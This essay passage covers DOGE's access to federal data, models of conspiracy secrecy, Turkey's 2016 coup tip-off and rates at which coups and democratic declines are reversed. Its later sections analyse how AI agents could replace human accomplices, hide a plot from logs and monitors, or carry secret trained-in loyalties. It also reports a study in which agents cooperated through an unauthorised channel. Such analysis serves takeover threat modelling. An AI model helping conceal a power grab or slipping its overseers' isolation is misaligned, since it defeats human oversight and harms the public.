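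Trump's executive order of 20 January required agencies to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. A DOGE affiliate joined the health department the day after the order and received administrator access to its grant payment system on his second day there, according to a later ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps federal employment records, gave 20 people linked to DOGE access to at least 14 systems by 6 March, according to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act by Giving DOGE Broad Access*. Nearly all of them received administrator permissions, while some of OPM's own database administrators temporarily lost theirs. The Treasury also gave a DOGE team access to the systems of its payment bureau, which handles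 more than 80 percent of federal payments, according to JURIST's *US judge declines to block DOGE team from Treasury data access*.

The government relied on the president's orders and on an exception in the Privacy Act of 1974. The act generally forbids an agency to disclose people's records without their consent, but it lets the agency's own employees see records they need for their duties. Government lawyers argued that DOGE staff were employees of the agencies where they worked and needed the records to modernise software and detect fraud. They also argued that granting staff access was routine internal management, which courts could not review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law for challenging agency decisions.

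Unions, states and privacy groups replied that many of the recipients were outsiders or had no need for the records. Some also claimed that DOGE had exceeded its legal powers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Challenge to DOGE’s Unlawful Seizure of Payment System Data Advances* (2026) alleges that the takeover included locking out civil servants and firing those who protested.

| Records | Court and date | Decision |
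|---|---|---|
| Treasury payments, states' suit | New York, February 2025 | Limited access while the case continued |
| Treasury payments, unions' suit | Washington, March 2026 | Government won |
| Labour and health departments | Washington, March 2026 | Main claims need a trial or further evidence |
| Social Security | Full Fourth Circuit appeals court, April 2026 | Lifted temporary limits |
| OPM personnel records | New York, October 2026 | Access was unlawful |

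The states obtained the earliest court order. On 8 February 2025, nineteen days after the executive order, a judge limited access to the Treasury systems to career staff who needed them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*. The court later also allowed access for DOGE staff who had completed vetting and training. The government appealed, and in March 2026 the states argued in their *Brief for State Appellees* (2026) that the appeal had become moot.

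The unions' Treasury case failed because the court found no final decision that it could review. In the *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the access "unprecedented", but she found that the Treasury had employed everyone it authorised and so treated the arrangement as internal data sharing. One former team member had emailed records to another agency, but nothing suggested that the Treasury had approved it. The ruling did not settle whether each person needed the records. ABA Banking Journal's *D.C. District Court grants Treasury Department summary judgment* (2026) notes that other legal remedies remained available, including claims under the Privacy Act.

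In the Social Security case, the Supreme Court and the full appeals court also left open whether DOGE's access to the data was lawful, according to MeriTalk's *Appeals Court Clears DOGE Access to SSA Data, New Privacy Concerns Mount* (2026). The Supreme Court suspended the trial judge's limits on access in June 2025, and the appeals court lifted them in April 2026 because the unions had not shown that they needed emergency protection. By then the government had admitted that some of its earlier evidence was wrong. In January 2026 it disclosed that a DOGE team member had signed a voter data agreement with a group seeking to overturn election results in certain states, Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026) reports. The trial judge, Ellen Hollander, has since let the unions demand more evidence, according to Law & Crime's *Unions notch discovery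 win in DOGE case*. Her *Order* (2026) of 26 June rejected a government request to rescind or suspend one of her April orders.

The challengers' clearest victory came on 20 October 2026, when Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act. Biometric Update's *U.S. judge finds DOGE access to federal personnel data violated privacy law* reports that OPM's former chief information officer had testified that the agency granted some access in case DOGE staff needed it later, although it could fulfil a new request within minutes. Cote has not yet decided on a remedy. According to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules*, the U.S. DOGE Service continued after a temporary DOGE organisation expired in July, so she rejected the argument that the case was moot.

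Fourteen months earlier, an appeals panel had ruled two to one that unions were unlikely to win a similar case about OPM and two other agencies, according to TRT World's *US court allows Trump's DOGE to access sensitive data*. Cote had a much fuller record and sits in a different circuit, but appeals judges may still disagree with her. In July 2026, a judge refused to dismiss another case covering both the Treasury and OPM, according to FedScoop's *Judge rejects move to dismiss case on DOGE access*.

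### What the access disputes show

Officials can grant powerful permissions within days, without a new law, and courts may take far longer to decide whether they acted lawfully. Cote ruled twenty-one months after OPM began granting access, and by then OPM had withdrawn it.

The disputes don't show that control of the government changed hands. An elected president publicly ordered the access and could have ended it. Power moved within the executive, from career staff towards a team that answered to him. Judges could also block the team, and at the Treasury they did so within three weeks. Access to personnel files is a separate issue from whether the president took power that belonged to Congress, which is part of the concern behind V-Dem's finding on the United States.

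Being able to read a record is also different from being able to change it or stop a payment. The Treasury acknowledged that it had mistakenly given one DOGE employee editing rights in a payment database for a brief period, but officials said he never used them. Administrator rights at OPM were potentially more serious. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion and Order* (2025) describes the plaintiffs' allegation that these rights let DOGE staff alter records of their own activity. OPM's internal inquiry in 2026 found no evidence that DOGE staff had copied the plaintiffs' data out of its systems, but it relied partly on access logs, which are weaker evidence if the people under investigation could have edited them.

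### Control in a government that runs on AI

No government runs on AI systems yet, so applying the tests to one relies on reasoning rather than evidence. Suppose a benefits ministry replaces most of its clerks with AI agents. The agents take orders from the minister, but they also follow standing instructions from a four-person technical office, which decides what each agent may do. One evening the office adds an instruction to hold payments to certain charities until the office approves them. By morning every agent is complying. The minister is still formally in charge, and no law has changed.

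The minister could apply the obedience test by ordering a small payment to one of those charities and checking whether it arrives. The blocking test is harder because several people might be able to stop the agents. The technical office can change their instructions or permissions, the company that supplies the model can update it, and whoever runs the data centre can switch it off. If the minister can dismiss the four officials and give their passwords to someone else, she still has final control. If only the officials can issue new passwords, dismissing them may change nothing until outside engineers regain access, which could take weeks.

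An auditor could find the office's added line by reading the instructions, but a secret loyalty trained into the model would be harder to find because it would not appear there.

The example assumes that one office both writes instructions and grants permissions. If two separate offices had to approve each change, neither could redirect the payments alone. It also assumes that the ministry no longer has clerks who could pay the charities by hand. A government that used AI to draft letters but kept human control of payments would be much less exposed, even with the same model.

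### Does using hidden control reveal it?

Hidden control may last longer if the controllers use it lightly, because light use is harder to detect. Heavy use is likely to reveal it, since charities that stop receiving money will complain and someone will eventually trace the delay to the technical office.

Suppose that a share $p$ of payments normally arrives late, and that hidden control raises the share to $q$ for the government's critics. A common rule of thumb treats a result as suspicious when it is three standard deviations above what chance would produce. The expected excess reaches that level after about

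$$n = \frac{9p(1-p)}{(q-p)^2}$$

payments. If 10 percent of payments are normally late and the office makes 30 percent of its critics' payments late, the pattern stands out after about 20 payments. If it raises the share only to 15 percent, the pattern takes about 324. At 40 such payments a year, an auditor would notice heavy interference in six months and light interference in about eight years. This assumes that the auditor records delays and knows which charities to compare. Without those records, even heavy interference could pass for ordinary inefficiency.

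Light interference also achieves less, so the objection does limit what anyone can do with hidden control over a long period. But some takeovers require using hidden control only once. The public learned of Bourguiba's removal within hours, and Ben Ali still ruled for 23 years. Discovery ends hidden control only if the people who discover it can still block it. The charities' complaints would help if the minister could shut the technical office out of the system, but not if the office had already used its permissions to shut her out.

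## Does secrecy depend on the number of accomplices?

Ben Ali had to keep his plan from Bourguiba only until the next morning. Plots that need more people usually take longer to prepare, and any accomplice could talk. If AI did the accomplices' work, fewer people would know about the plot. How much safer this would make the plot depends on how much faster secrets leak when more people share them.

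### Grimes's model

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) uses a simple model of how secrecy depends on the number of accomplices to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. The model assumes that everyone involved tries to keep the secret, that each person has the same small chance of revealing it in any year, and that a single leak exposes the whole conspiracy. It leaves out discovery by outsiders.

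If $N$ people know the secret and each has a chance $p$ of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one of them leaks it that year is

$$\phi = 1-(1-p)^N$$

Grimes treats $\phi$ as the average number of leaks per year. The chance that the secret has come out after $t$ years is then

$$L = 1-e^{-t\phi}$$

To estimate $p$, Grimes used three secrets that came out. Edward Snowden revealed the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. An FBI scientist exposed misleading forensic work at the bureau. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it was exposed, and calculated the lowest value of $p$ consistent with that assumption.

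| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He then used the lowest rate, which favours the conspirators. Even so, a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have had a 95 percent chance of exposure within 3.7 years. To keep the risk of exposure below 5 percent for ten years, a conspiracy could include at most 1,257 people. For a century, the limit would be 125.

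The formula isn't suitable for large plots that last only months. Because $\phi$ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so a conspiracy of a billion people would still take about three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure.

### The correction and the critics

Grimes also modelled conspiracies whose members gradually die. In his graphs, the chance that such a secret had come out rose for some years and then fell. A commenter on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that this is impossible, since it would mean that exposed secrets became secret again. Grimes had put a changing leak rate into a formula that only works for a constant one. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced $t\phi$ with the sum of the leak rate over time:

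$$L = 1-e^{-\int_0^t \phi(s)\,ds}$$

His main results assumed a constant number of conspirators, so they did not change.

The leak rate is a more serious problem. Another commenter objected that three cases are too few, especially when one, the FBI case, gives a rate over fifty times higher than the other two. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That reasonably defends his argument against huge hoaxes, but it doesn't help much in predicting how long a real plot would stay secret. At the FBI rate, the limit for ten years falls from 1,257 people to about 21.

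Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all three cases are secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many never did, which would make the estimated leak rate too high. Grimes accepts that it might, but thinks his high headcounts more than offset this. For example, he counted the agency's entire staff as knowing about PRISM, when far fewer probably did, which lowers the estimated rate.

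Hagen also thinks Grimes counted far too many people in the imaginary conspiracies, since a few hundred might have been enough to fake a moon landing. The two overcounts would roughly cancel if the same share of staff knew the secret in both organisations, because the result depends almost entirely on $p$ multiplied by $N$. But if one in ten employees knew about PRISM and only one in a thousand at NASA needed to know about a moon hoax, the time to a 95 percent chance of exposure would rise from 3.7 to about 180 years.

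A leak may also fail to expose anything. An AT&T technician, Mark Klein, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data, and two agency employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward before Snowden. Hagen argues that they had little effect because they couldn't supply the kind of proof Snowden did. The Tuskegee researchers had even published their work in medical journals.

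Hagen's most important point for power grabs is that a conspiracy can succeed even if it is exposed later, as long as it stays secret until the conspirators have what they want. Grimes asks how long a secret can last, but coup plotters need to know whether theirs will last until the night of the coup.

### Why coup plots are easier to betray

Employees in Grimes's cases could keep a secret by continuing to do their jobs. Coup plotters have to ask armed officers to commit treason, and an officer who refuses still knows about the plan. If each officer has a 5 percent chance of reporting the approach, a plotter who approaches twenty has a 64 percent chance of exposure through recruitment alone.

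An officer who reports a coup plot also has much more to gain than Snowden, who took great risks to reveal a government's secret. The officer is helping the people who can reward or pardon him. He doesn't need much proof either, because a government that fears a coup may act on suspicion.

Imagine that an officer values a successful coup at 10, a failed one at −20 because he would go to prison, and informing at 2. If the coup has a probability $s$ of succeeding, he should join only if

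$$10s-20(1-s)>2$$

which requires $s$ to be above 0.73. About half of coup attempts fail, so an officer who cared only about these payoffs would usually inform. Many officers join anyway, presumably because they are loyal to friends, believe in the cause or overestimate their chances. Plotters therefore have to know a good deal about the people they approach, and they sometimes get it wrong.

### The major who informed

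Turkish plotters made this mistake in July 2016. On 14 July an army pilot telephoned another pilot, a major on leave whom the press identifies only as O.K., according to a commander's witness statement quoted in Cumhuriyet's *The enigma of the coup tip-off officer*. O.K. later said the man who approached him knew that O.K. belonged to the movement of the preacher Fethullah Gülen, which Turkey's government blames for the coup. The plotters may have taken this as a sign that they could trust him, but O.K. said it made him suspect treason, according to Daily Sabah's *No charges for officer who said coup is coming* (2018).

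At about 2:30 p.m. on 15 July, O.K. went to the national intelligence agency's headquarters and told officials that a helicopter was coming to seize the agency's director, Hakan Fidan. He also recalled saying "There may be a coup", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish major says he notified intelligence agency of possible coup attempt*.

Fidan went to see Hulusi Akar, the chief of the general staff, who closed the airspace. The plotters realised something was wrong and began at 8:30 that evening instead of 3 a.m. Cumhuriyet's *15 July’s enigmatic figure escapes prosecution* reports that Fidan and Akar had discussed only the threat to Fidan, not a coup, and that neither directly told the president or the prime minister. Al-Monitor (2016) reports that the agency had received similar raw warnings before, and that the plotters were more numerous and better organised than officials first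 thought.

O.K.'s warning came more than twelve hours before the planned start. It didn't prevent the coup attempt, but the plotters had to begin six and a half hours early, when most of the country was still awake and could respond to Erdoğan's appeal. Officers' refusals mattered too. *Turkey's Failed Coup* reports that most senior commanders declined to take part, so the plotters held them hostage and sent orders through the general staff to make it look as if the whole command supported the coup. General Ümit Dündar, commander of the First Army, told Erdoğan about the plot.

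Prosecutors did not charge O.K., although he admitted abandoning his post. His account of his motives calls for some caution because he had strong reasons to present himself as loyal. Daily Sabah supports the government, and Cumhuriyet found it striking that the indictment said so little about him. The newspapers agree that he gave a warning on the afternoon of 15 July, but it is much less clear how well officials understood it.

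### How the number of people changes the risk

For a plot that lasts months, it is simpler to count each person's monthly chances of leaking directly. If $N$ people know about a plot for $m$ months and each has an independent chance $p$ of leaking it in any month, the chance of at least one leak is

$$L = 1-(1-p)^{mN}$$

Assuming a $p$ of 2 percent and a plot lasting six months, the chance of a leak is 99.8 percent with 50 people and 30.5 percent with three. Grimes's formula gives similar results, 97.8 and 29.7 percent.

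Nobody has measured the 2 percent figure. The Cline Center's list of coup events includes 281 conspiracies, 24 percent of the total, which the Center's earlier description of the data calls "thwarted conspiracies". If every plot on the list had involved ten people for six months, and any leak had stopped it, a leak rate of about 0.5 percent per person per month would account for the 24 percent.

The true rate could be much higher, because some plots leak and go ahead anyway, as Turkey's did, and others collapse unrecorded. The rate could also be lower, because informers didn't necessarily expose all 281 conspiracies and some of the plots may never have existed. The Center for Systemic Peace partly addresses this problem by coding alleged plots separately in its own data.

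Many more people can also take part in a coup than know about it. Soldiers may follow an order to guard a television station without knowing why. If only five of the 50 people in the example understand the plan, the chance of a leak falls from 99.8 to 45 percent. By telling people less, plotters can gain some of the secrecy that AI might offer, though soldiers who learn the truth on the night of the coup may change sides.

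### When leaks are not independent

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper that uses Grimes's corrected formula, describes leaks as independent and the process as "memoryless", meaning past events don't affect the chance of a leak. Neither assumption fits a coup plot well. Plotters often belong to the same regiment or movement, so whatever makes one of them loyal or frightened tends to affect the others too.

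If half of all plots were close-knit, with a leak rate of 0.1 percent per person per month, and the other half were loose, with a rate of 3.9 percent, the average would still be 2 percent.

| | Plot of 50 | Plot of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Every plot leaks at 2 percent | 99.8% | 30.5% |
| Half leak at 0.1 percent, half at 3.9 percent | 63% | 26% |
| Everyone leaks together or nobody does | 11% | 11% |

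The chance that a plot of 50 leaks falls by more than a third, because close-knit plots often stay secret even when large. In the extreme case in the last row, a plot of 50 is as safe as a plot of one. Whenever leak rates vary between plots but the average stays the same, the overall chance of a leak falls. How much it falls depends on the rates and the size of the plot. With the rates in the second row, a plot of 1,000 would still almost certainly leak, but cutting a plot from 50 people to three improves secrecy less than the simple calculation suggests.

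Fear can have the opposite effect. An officer who thinks a colleague is about to inform has a reason to inform first, since informing early may improve his chance of a pardon. Suppose that an arrest raises each plotter's monthly chance of leaking from 2 to 10 percent for one of the six months. The chance that a three-person plot leaks during the six months rises from 30.5 to 46 percent, while a 50-person plot was almost certain to leak even without the arrest.

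The leak rate may also rise as a plot grows. Plotters presumably start with the people they trust most, so the fiftieth recruit is likely to be less reliable than the third. This would make size matter more and could offset some of the protection that close-knit groups provide.

### Replacing accomplices with AI

If AI systems replaced 47 of a plot's 50 members, the chance that a human accomplice would leak it would fall from 99.8 to 30.5 percent. If half of all plots are close-knit, the chance would fall from 63 to 26 percent. These figures assume that the AI systems never give the plot away and that no outsider notices what they are doing.

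Some AI systems might report the plot or refuse to help. The number of copies a plotter uses may matter little, because copies of one model are much more alike than soldiers are. If 1,000 soldiers each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting an illegal order, at least one would almost certainly report it. If 1,000 copies of a model received the same instructions and always responded alike, the chance of any report would stay at 1 percent. In practice, the chance would lie between these two figures, because different copies would see different information.

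Using models from several developers would restore some independence. If each of three unrelated models had a 20 percent chance of reporting a plot, a plotter who needed all three would face a 49 percent chance of exposure instead of 20 percent.

A plotter could also test a model before relying on it, for example by presenting the plan as fiction. Testing a colonel's loyalty this way would be a serious risk. But the tests would leave records unless the plotter controlled the logs, and Forethought wants AI companies to record and review how their own staff use models. It points out that one conversation may look innocent, since engineers search for software flaws to fix them as well as to exploit them. Reviewers may therefore need to compare many conversations to detect a plot.

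These safeguards are weakest against the people who run the company. Forethought notes that employees of AI companies already use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety restrictions, and that a chief executive could demand access without monitoring. Logs offer little protection against people who can switch them off, so Forethought recommends security measures that work even against senior executives.

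Automatic reporting could also produce so many false alarms that reviewers miss a real one. If a system wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, and people held a million conversations a day, reviewers would receive 100 false alarms daily. A report from a fellow officer is much harder to ignore, although officials did not alert the president directly even after O.K.'s warning.

AI systems also need data centres, software updates and electricity, and the people who provide these may notice something even if nobody told them about the plot. If each of the three remaining plotters has a 2 percent chance of leaking per month, the chance of exposure over six months is 30.5 percent. Adding ten outside engineers, each with a 1 percent chance per month of noticing and reporting something, raises it to 62 percent. The result depends heavily on whether the engineers can see what the systems are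 doing. If they see only that a data centre is busy, their chance of noticing may be close to zero.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents cooperated for several days through an unauthorised channel, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Investigators could later reconstruct most of this from messages and transcripts, though with gaps. Such records could help convict a plotter who failed, but they would protect a government only if someone independent read them before the plotter took control.

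### What would stay visible

| Stage | What AI could hide | What people could still see |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Research, drafting and the choice of targets | Little, apart from logs and heavy use of computers |
| Recruitment | Most of it, by making many recruits unnecessary | Approaches to anyone whose help the plot still needs |
| Building a force | Design work and the intended use | Land, factories, purchases and electricity use |
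| Taking control | Who is giving the orders | Arrests, blocked buildings or payments that stop |
| Consolidation | How the ruler chooses whom to target | Dismissals, prosecutions, new laws and postponed elections |

AI would add the most secrecy during planning and recruitment, when a betrayal can still give the government time to act. A plotter who already commanded automated forces could also skip much of the work of building them, and might reveal very little before the takeover began. A plotter who still had to build them would need supplies and factories, which are hard to conceal even if no humans work there.

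Taking control has to affect what people can do, and those people will notice. They may take months to find out who is responsible for a small change, such as a delay in paying a few charities, but everyone knows within hours when soldiers or machines surround a parliament.

In Turkey, the warning came after a plotter telephoned a pilot. If the helicopters had flown themselves, the plotter might not have needed to call. Without that call, Fidan would have had only minutes to respond after seeing the helicopter land, instead of an afternoon.

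## How often coups and gradual takeovers are reversed

Exposing a takeover helps only if someone can still reverse it. Published estimates of how often countries reverse a decline in democracy range from 42 to 70 percent, and much of the difference comes from researchers using different denominators.

### Attempts and successes

Suppose that half of 100 coup attempts fail, and that opponents later undo 30 percent of the 50 that succeed. Then 65 of the 100 attempts achieved nothing lasting, but opponents reversed only 15 of the 50 successes. Someone could truthfully say that 65 percent of coups are reversed, or that 30 percent are. If $f$ is the share of attempts that fail and $r$ is the share of successes that opponents later undo, the first figure is

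$$R = f + (1-f)\,r$$

A fair comparison of coups and gradual takeovers has to use the same figure for both. Otherwise coups can look easier to reverse because failed coups are on record, while abandoned attempts to weaken a court are mostly forgotten.

The share of coup attempts that fail, $f$, is fairly well known. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) counts 477 attempts by soldiers between 1950 and 2017, of which 229 succeeded and 52 percent failed. In the five other lists it compares with its own, between 49 and 60 percent failed. Part of the variation comes from definitions. For example, Albrecht and colleagues count a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for ten days, while Powell and Thyne require seven.

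On average, about half of coup attempts succeed, but the rate varies much more with the plotters' position than with the list of coups used. Attempts led by people already in the political elite, such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff or members of a junta, succeeded 76 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for those led by officers outside that elite.

### After a successful coup

Estimating $r$ is harder because researchers disagree about what counts as undoing a coup. Many look for competitive elections. The political scientists Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found that most successful coups before 1991 left their leaders durably in power, while most in the following decade led to competitive elections within five years.

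But an election may not reverse a coup. Bainimarama won Fiji's election eight years after his coup, and Albrecht and colleagues cite Oisín Tansey's argument that some plotters hold elections to satisfy foreign governments and then return as authoritarian rulers. Many coups also overthrow dictators, and an election after one of those may create a democracy rather than restore one.

Albrecht and colleagues looked only at dictatorships and at what tended to follow a coup attempt within about two years. Attempts by officers outside the elite roughly doubled the chance of a transition to democracy, while attempts by insiders had no statistically significant effect. They conclude that the democratizing effect comes exclusively from outsiders, but their estimates don't quite support that. The coefficients are 0.80 for outsiders and 0.50 for insiders, with standard errors of 0.33 and 0.37, so the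 gap could easily be chance. Both kinds of attempt more clearly helped one dictatorship replace another, raising the chance of that about sevenfold for outsiders and more than tenfold for insiders.

### Leaders who extend their own rule

In *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, Zhu Qi compares leaders who came to power in coups with leaders who stayed beyond their lawful terms by extra-constitutional means. Zhu calls the second route an "autocoup". The category is broader than self-coups because an autocoup needn't be sudden. Vladimir Putin counts from 2008, when he went from president of Russia to prime minister but kept de facto control.

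Zhu finds 83 attempted autocoups between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 succeeded. The failure rate of 23 percent is less than half the rate for coups. Sitting leaders already control the state, and they can also test support for extending their time in office and quietly drop the idea without it being recorded as a failure.

Among leaders who lasted at least 180 days, those who extended their own rule stayed an average of 9.4 years past the end of their lawful terms, while those installed by coups stayed an average of 6.6 years. Rivals or protesters forced out 34 percent of the leaders who extended their rule (20 of 58) and 49 percent of those installed by coups (75 of 152).

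The evidence that coups produce more fragile rulers disappears in Zhu's preferred model, which follows each leader over time and adjusts for the type of regime, the economy and political violence. Leaders who took power in an autocoup faced 1.22 times the removal risk of leaders who took office by regular means, and coup leaders faced 1.26 times that risk, but neither increase was statistically significant. The type of regime mattered far more, since leaders of military regimes faced about three times the risk of leaders of dominant-party regimes.

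The adjustment may remove too much, though, because coups often create military regimes. If a coup makes a ruler vulnerable by surrounding him with armed rivals, comparing him only with other military rulers hides part of the coup's effect. We therefore can't tell from either the unadjusted gap or the adjusted result whether the way leaders take power determines how long they last.

Removing a ruler is also different from reversing a takeover. In Zhu's data, a general overthrown by another general counts as ousted, but a ruler who loses an election does not. Pinochet left after losing a plebiscite, so he would presumably not count as ousted.

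Zhu also looks at Polity scores, which rate countries' political institutions from autocratic to democratic. Scores typically return to their earlier level within two years of a coup, but keep falling in the two years after an autocoup. This is some evidence that leaders who extend their own rule do more lasting damage. But where the coup overthrew a dictator, the score was already low beforehand, and its return to that level may mean only that another dictatorship has replaced the first.

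### Declines that become U-turns

The largest body of evidence on reversal comes from V-Dem's data on autocratization. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) identifies 98 declines in democracy between 1900 and 2022, in 65 countries, that led directly to a recovery soon afterwards. Nord later updated the count to 102 of 198 episodes by 2023.

*U-turns*, a later policy brief by Nord and Lindberg (V-Dem Institute, 2025), gives separate reversal rates for countries that were democracies when the decline began.

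| Episodes counted | Period | Share that became U-turns |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1900–2022 | 48% |
| All | 1900–2023 | 52% |
| All | Last 30 years, to 2022 | 70% |
| Those that began in democracies | 1900–2023 | 46% |
| Those that began in democracies | 1994–2023 | 42% |
| Those in which democracy broke down | 1994–2023 | 54% |

The last two rows are approximate. Based on the brief's totals of 64 episodes and 41 breakdowns, they correspond to about 27 and 22 U-turns respectively.

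V-Dem's U-turn figures don't measure how often gradual takeovers are reversed, because they include declines in democracy from any cause. They count South Korea's recovery in 2017 from executive encroachment, but also recoveries in Argentina after its 1966 coup, the Netherlands after German occupation and Costa Rica after a civil war. They also include countries that were not democracies. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) point out in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* that 36 of the 68 U-turns that restored roughly the earlier level began and ended below the usual threshold for democracy.

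The 70 percent figure may be too high. Nord and colleagues count recoveries that began within five years of the end of a decline, which seems to leave out declines still under way, and those likely include some of the hardest to reverse. If, for example, 70 of 100 finished declines became U-turns but only 10 of 40 unfinished ones eventually do, the overall rate would be 80 of 140, or 57 percent.

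In another respect, the method understates reversal because it measures only quick recoveries. Nord and colleagues treat Pinochet's Chile as a durable dictatorship, so its return to democracy in 1990 doesn't count as a U-turn. They also show that recovery rarely comes in time to save the original democracy. Of the 44 turnarounds that began in democracies, 39 passed through a period of autocracy first.

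How quickly opponents respond seems to matter a great deal. According to the V-Dem Institute, opponents in successful cases halted democratic decline after about four years on average and reversed it after about six. No country whose democracy broke down had returned to its earlier level after a decline lasting more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia. This pattern is based on few cases, and a leader who survives ten years may simply have been stronger from the start.

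### How long recoveries last

Bianchi and colleagues think U-turns give false comfort. They took U-turns that ended in democracy and checked whether the country kept its new level of democracy for five years, meaning it lost no more than 0.05 on V-Dem's electoral index. They report that nearly 90 percent have failed this test since 1994.

The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. It lists 19 turnarounds before 1994 and 21 after, and reports that 81.8 percent of the earlier ones lasted but only two, or 10.5 percent, of the later ones did. Two of 21 is 9.5 percent, not 10.5, which would be two of 19. No whole number of cases out of 19 gives 81.8 percent, but 18 of 22 does. According to a note, five of the later turnarounds ended in 2022, too recently to judge, and excluding them gives two of 16, or 12.5 percent. On any of these counts, between 87 and 91 percent of the later turnarounds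 failed or had not yet proved lasting, so the errors don't affect the main claim.

The test is strict. A country whose score slipped from 0.80 to 0.74 would fail it while remaining a healthy democracy, even though the drop is smaller than the 0.1 V-Dem requires to record a new episode of autocratization. The earlier recoveries also benefited from the spread of democracy worldwide at the time.

The two sets of findings are compatible because one is about whether countries recover and the other is about whether the recovery lasts. If 54 percent of broken democracies recover and 12.5 percent of those recoveries last, only about 7 percent of breakdowns lead to a recovery that passes the five-year test. This is a rough estimate, since the two groups of cases don't match exactly. The two countries that passed the test, Malawi and Mali, had both stopped being democracies by the sixth year, and Mali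 had coups in 2020 and 2021.

Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons for the relapses: officials loyal to the old government stay in their posts, new leaders like the powers they inherit, and foreign support for democracy has weakened. Sri Lanka illustrates the first two. Maithripala Sirisena defeated President Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2015 after promising to limit the presidency, but Rajapaksa's loyalists still filled many institutions. In 2018 Sirisena dismissed the prime minister and tried to replace him with Rajapaksa. The attempt failed, but Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency a year later.

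Such loyalists can obstruct a new government for years if it follows the existing rules when it tries to remove them, but breaking those rules gives the next government an excuse to do the same.

### How executive aggrandizement ends

*Beyond Democratic Backsliding* (Laebens 2023) isolates gradual takeovers by elected leaders. It identifies 26 leaders or governing parties between 1989 and 2019 that tried to weaken both the institutions that check the executive and the fairness of elections. By 2023, 22 of these cases had ended. Six of the 22 ended in what Laebens calls incumbent takeover, meaning that people could no longer expect to hold the leaders to account through institutions. Eleven ended with the leaders leaving through elections or term limits, and five with them leaving in other ways.

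Laebens also records which leaders had become dominant, with so much influence over the state that opponents could no longer compete on normal terms.

| Outcome | Dominant leaders | Other leaders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent takeover | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Election defeat or term limit | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Other exit | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 13 | 22 |

All six leaders who carried out takeovers are among the nine dominant leaders. (Laebens gives five of nine in her text, because there she counts leaders who served more than two terms, and Patrice Talon of Benin was still in his second.) The overlap is partly a matter of definition, because a leader normally has to win more than two terms to count as dominant, and a leader who has removed accountability is almost bound to dominate the state.

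Three dominant leaders lost power. Evo Morales of Bolivia fell to protests backed by the army. Nikola Gruevski of North Macedonia resigned after protests and international negotiations. Rafael Correa of Ecuador stepped down expecting to keep his influence, but his successor turned against him. Up to 2023, no dominant leader had lost power through an ordinary election or a term limit.

Of 22 attempts at aggrandizement, 16 (73 percent) failed, compared with 52 percent of coup attempts. The gradual route may therefore be riskier for the person who tries it. Of the 16 leaders who failed, ten later faced criminal charges and four went into exile.

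Laebens's choice of cases could have biased the 73 percent figure in either direction. V-Dem's scores tend to miss leaders who achieved very little. Laebens added three such leaders from other studies, all of whom lost power, and finding more would raise the failure rate. But she left out leaders who were the first to win office after a dictatorship, such as Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus, and including them might lower it. Failures may also be temporary. Donald Trump's case counts as an electoral defeat, but he returned to office in 2025.

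Laebens left four cases open, and most have since become clearer:

- In Poland, the Law and Justice party (PiS) lost its majority in October 2023. Since then, presidents aligned with PiS have been able to veto the new government's reforms.
- In Senegal, President Macky Sall postponed the 2024 election, but the Constitutional Council overruled him and an opposition candidate won.
- In Mexico, Andrés Manuel López Obrador left on time in 2024. His chosen successor won, and their party changed the constitution so that voters elect judges.
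- In India, Narendra Modi won a third term in 2024, but his party lost its majority and now depends on allies.

Poland and Senegal fit Laebens's category of institutional exits, and adding them would bring the count to 13 of 24 cases. Mexico would make it 14 of 25 if the category covers a leader who leaves office while his party keeps gaining power, though Laebens allows that a party can also carry out a takeover. India's case remains open.

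### Hungary's 2026 election

Hungary's was one of the six takeovers. On 12 April 2026, after Orbán had governed for sixteen years, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament and Orbán's Fidesz won 52, according to ČT24's *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky*, a review of the new government's first six months.

The result makes it harder to call any takeover by an elected leader complete. By Laebens's definition, Hungarians should no longer have been able to remove Orbán through institutions. Either they regained that ability or they had never quite lost it. While a government keeps winning elections, an observer can't easily tell whether it would leave after losing one.

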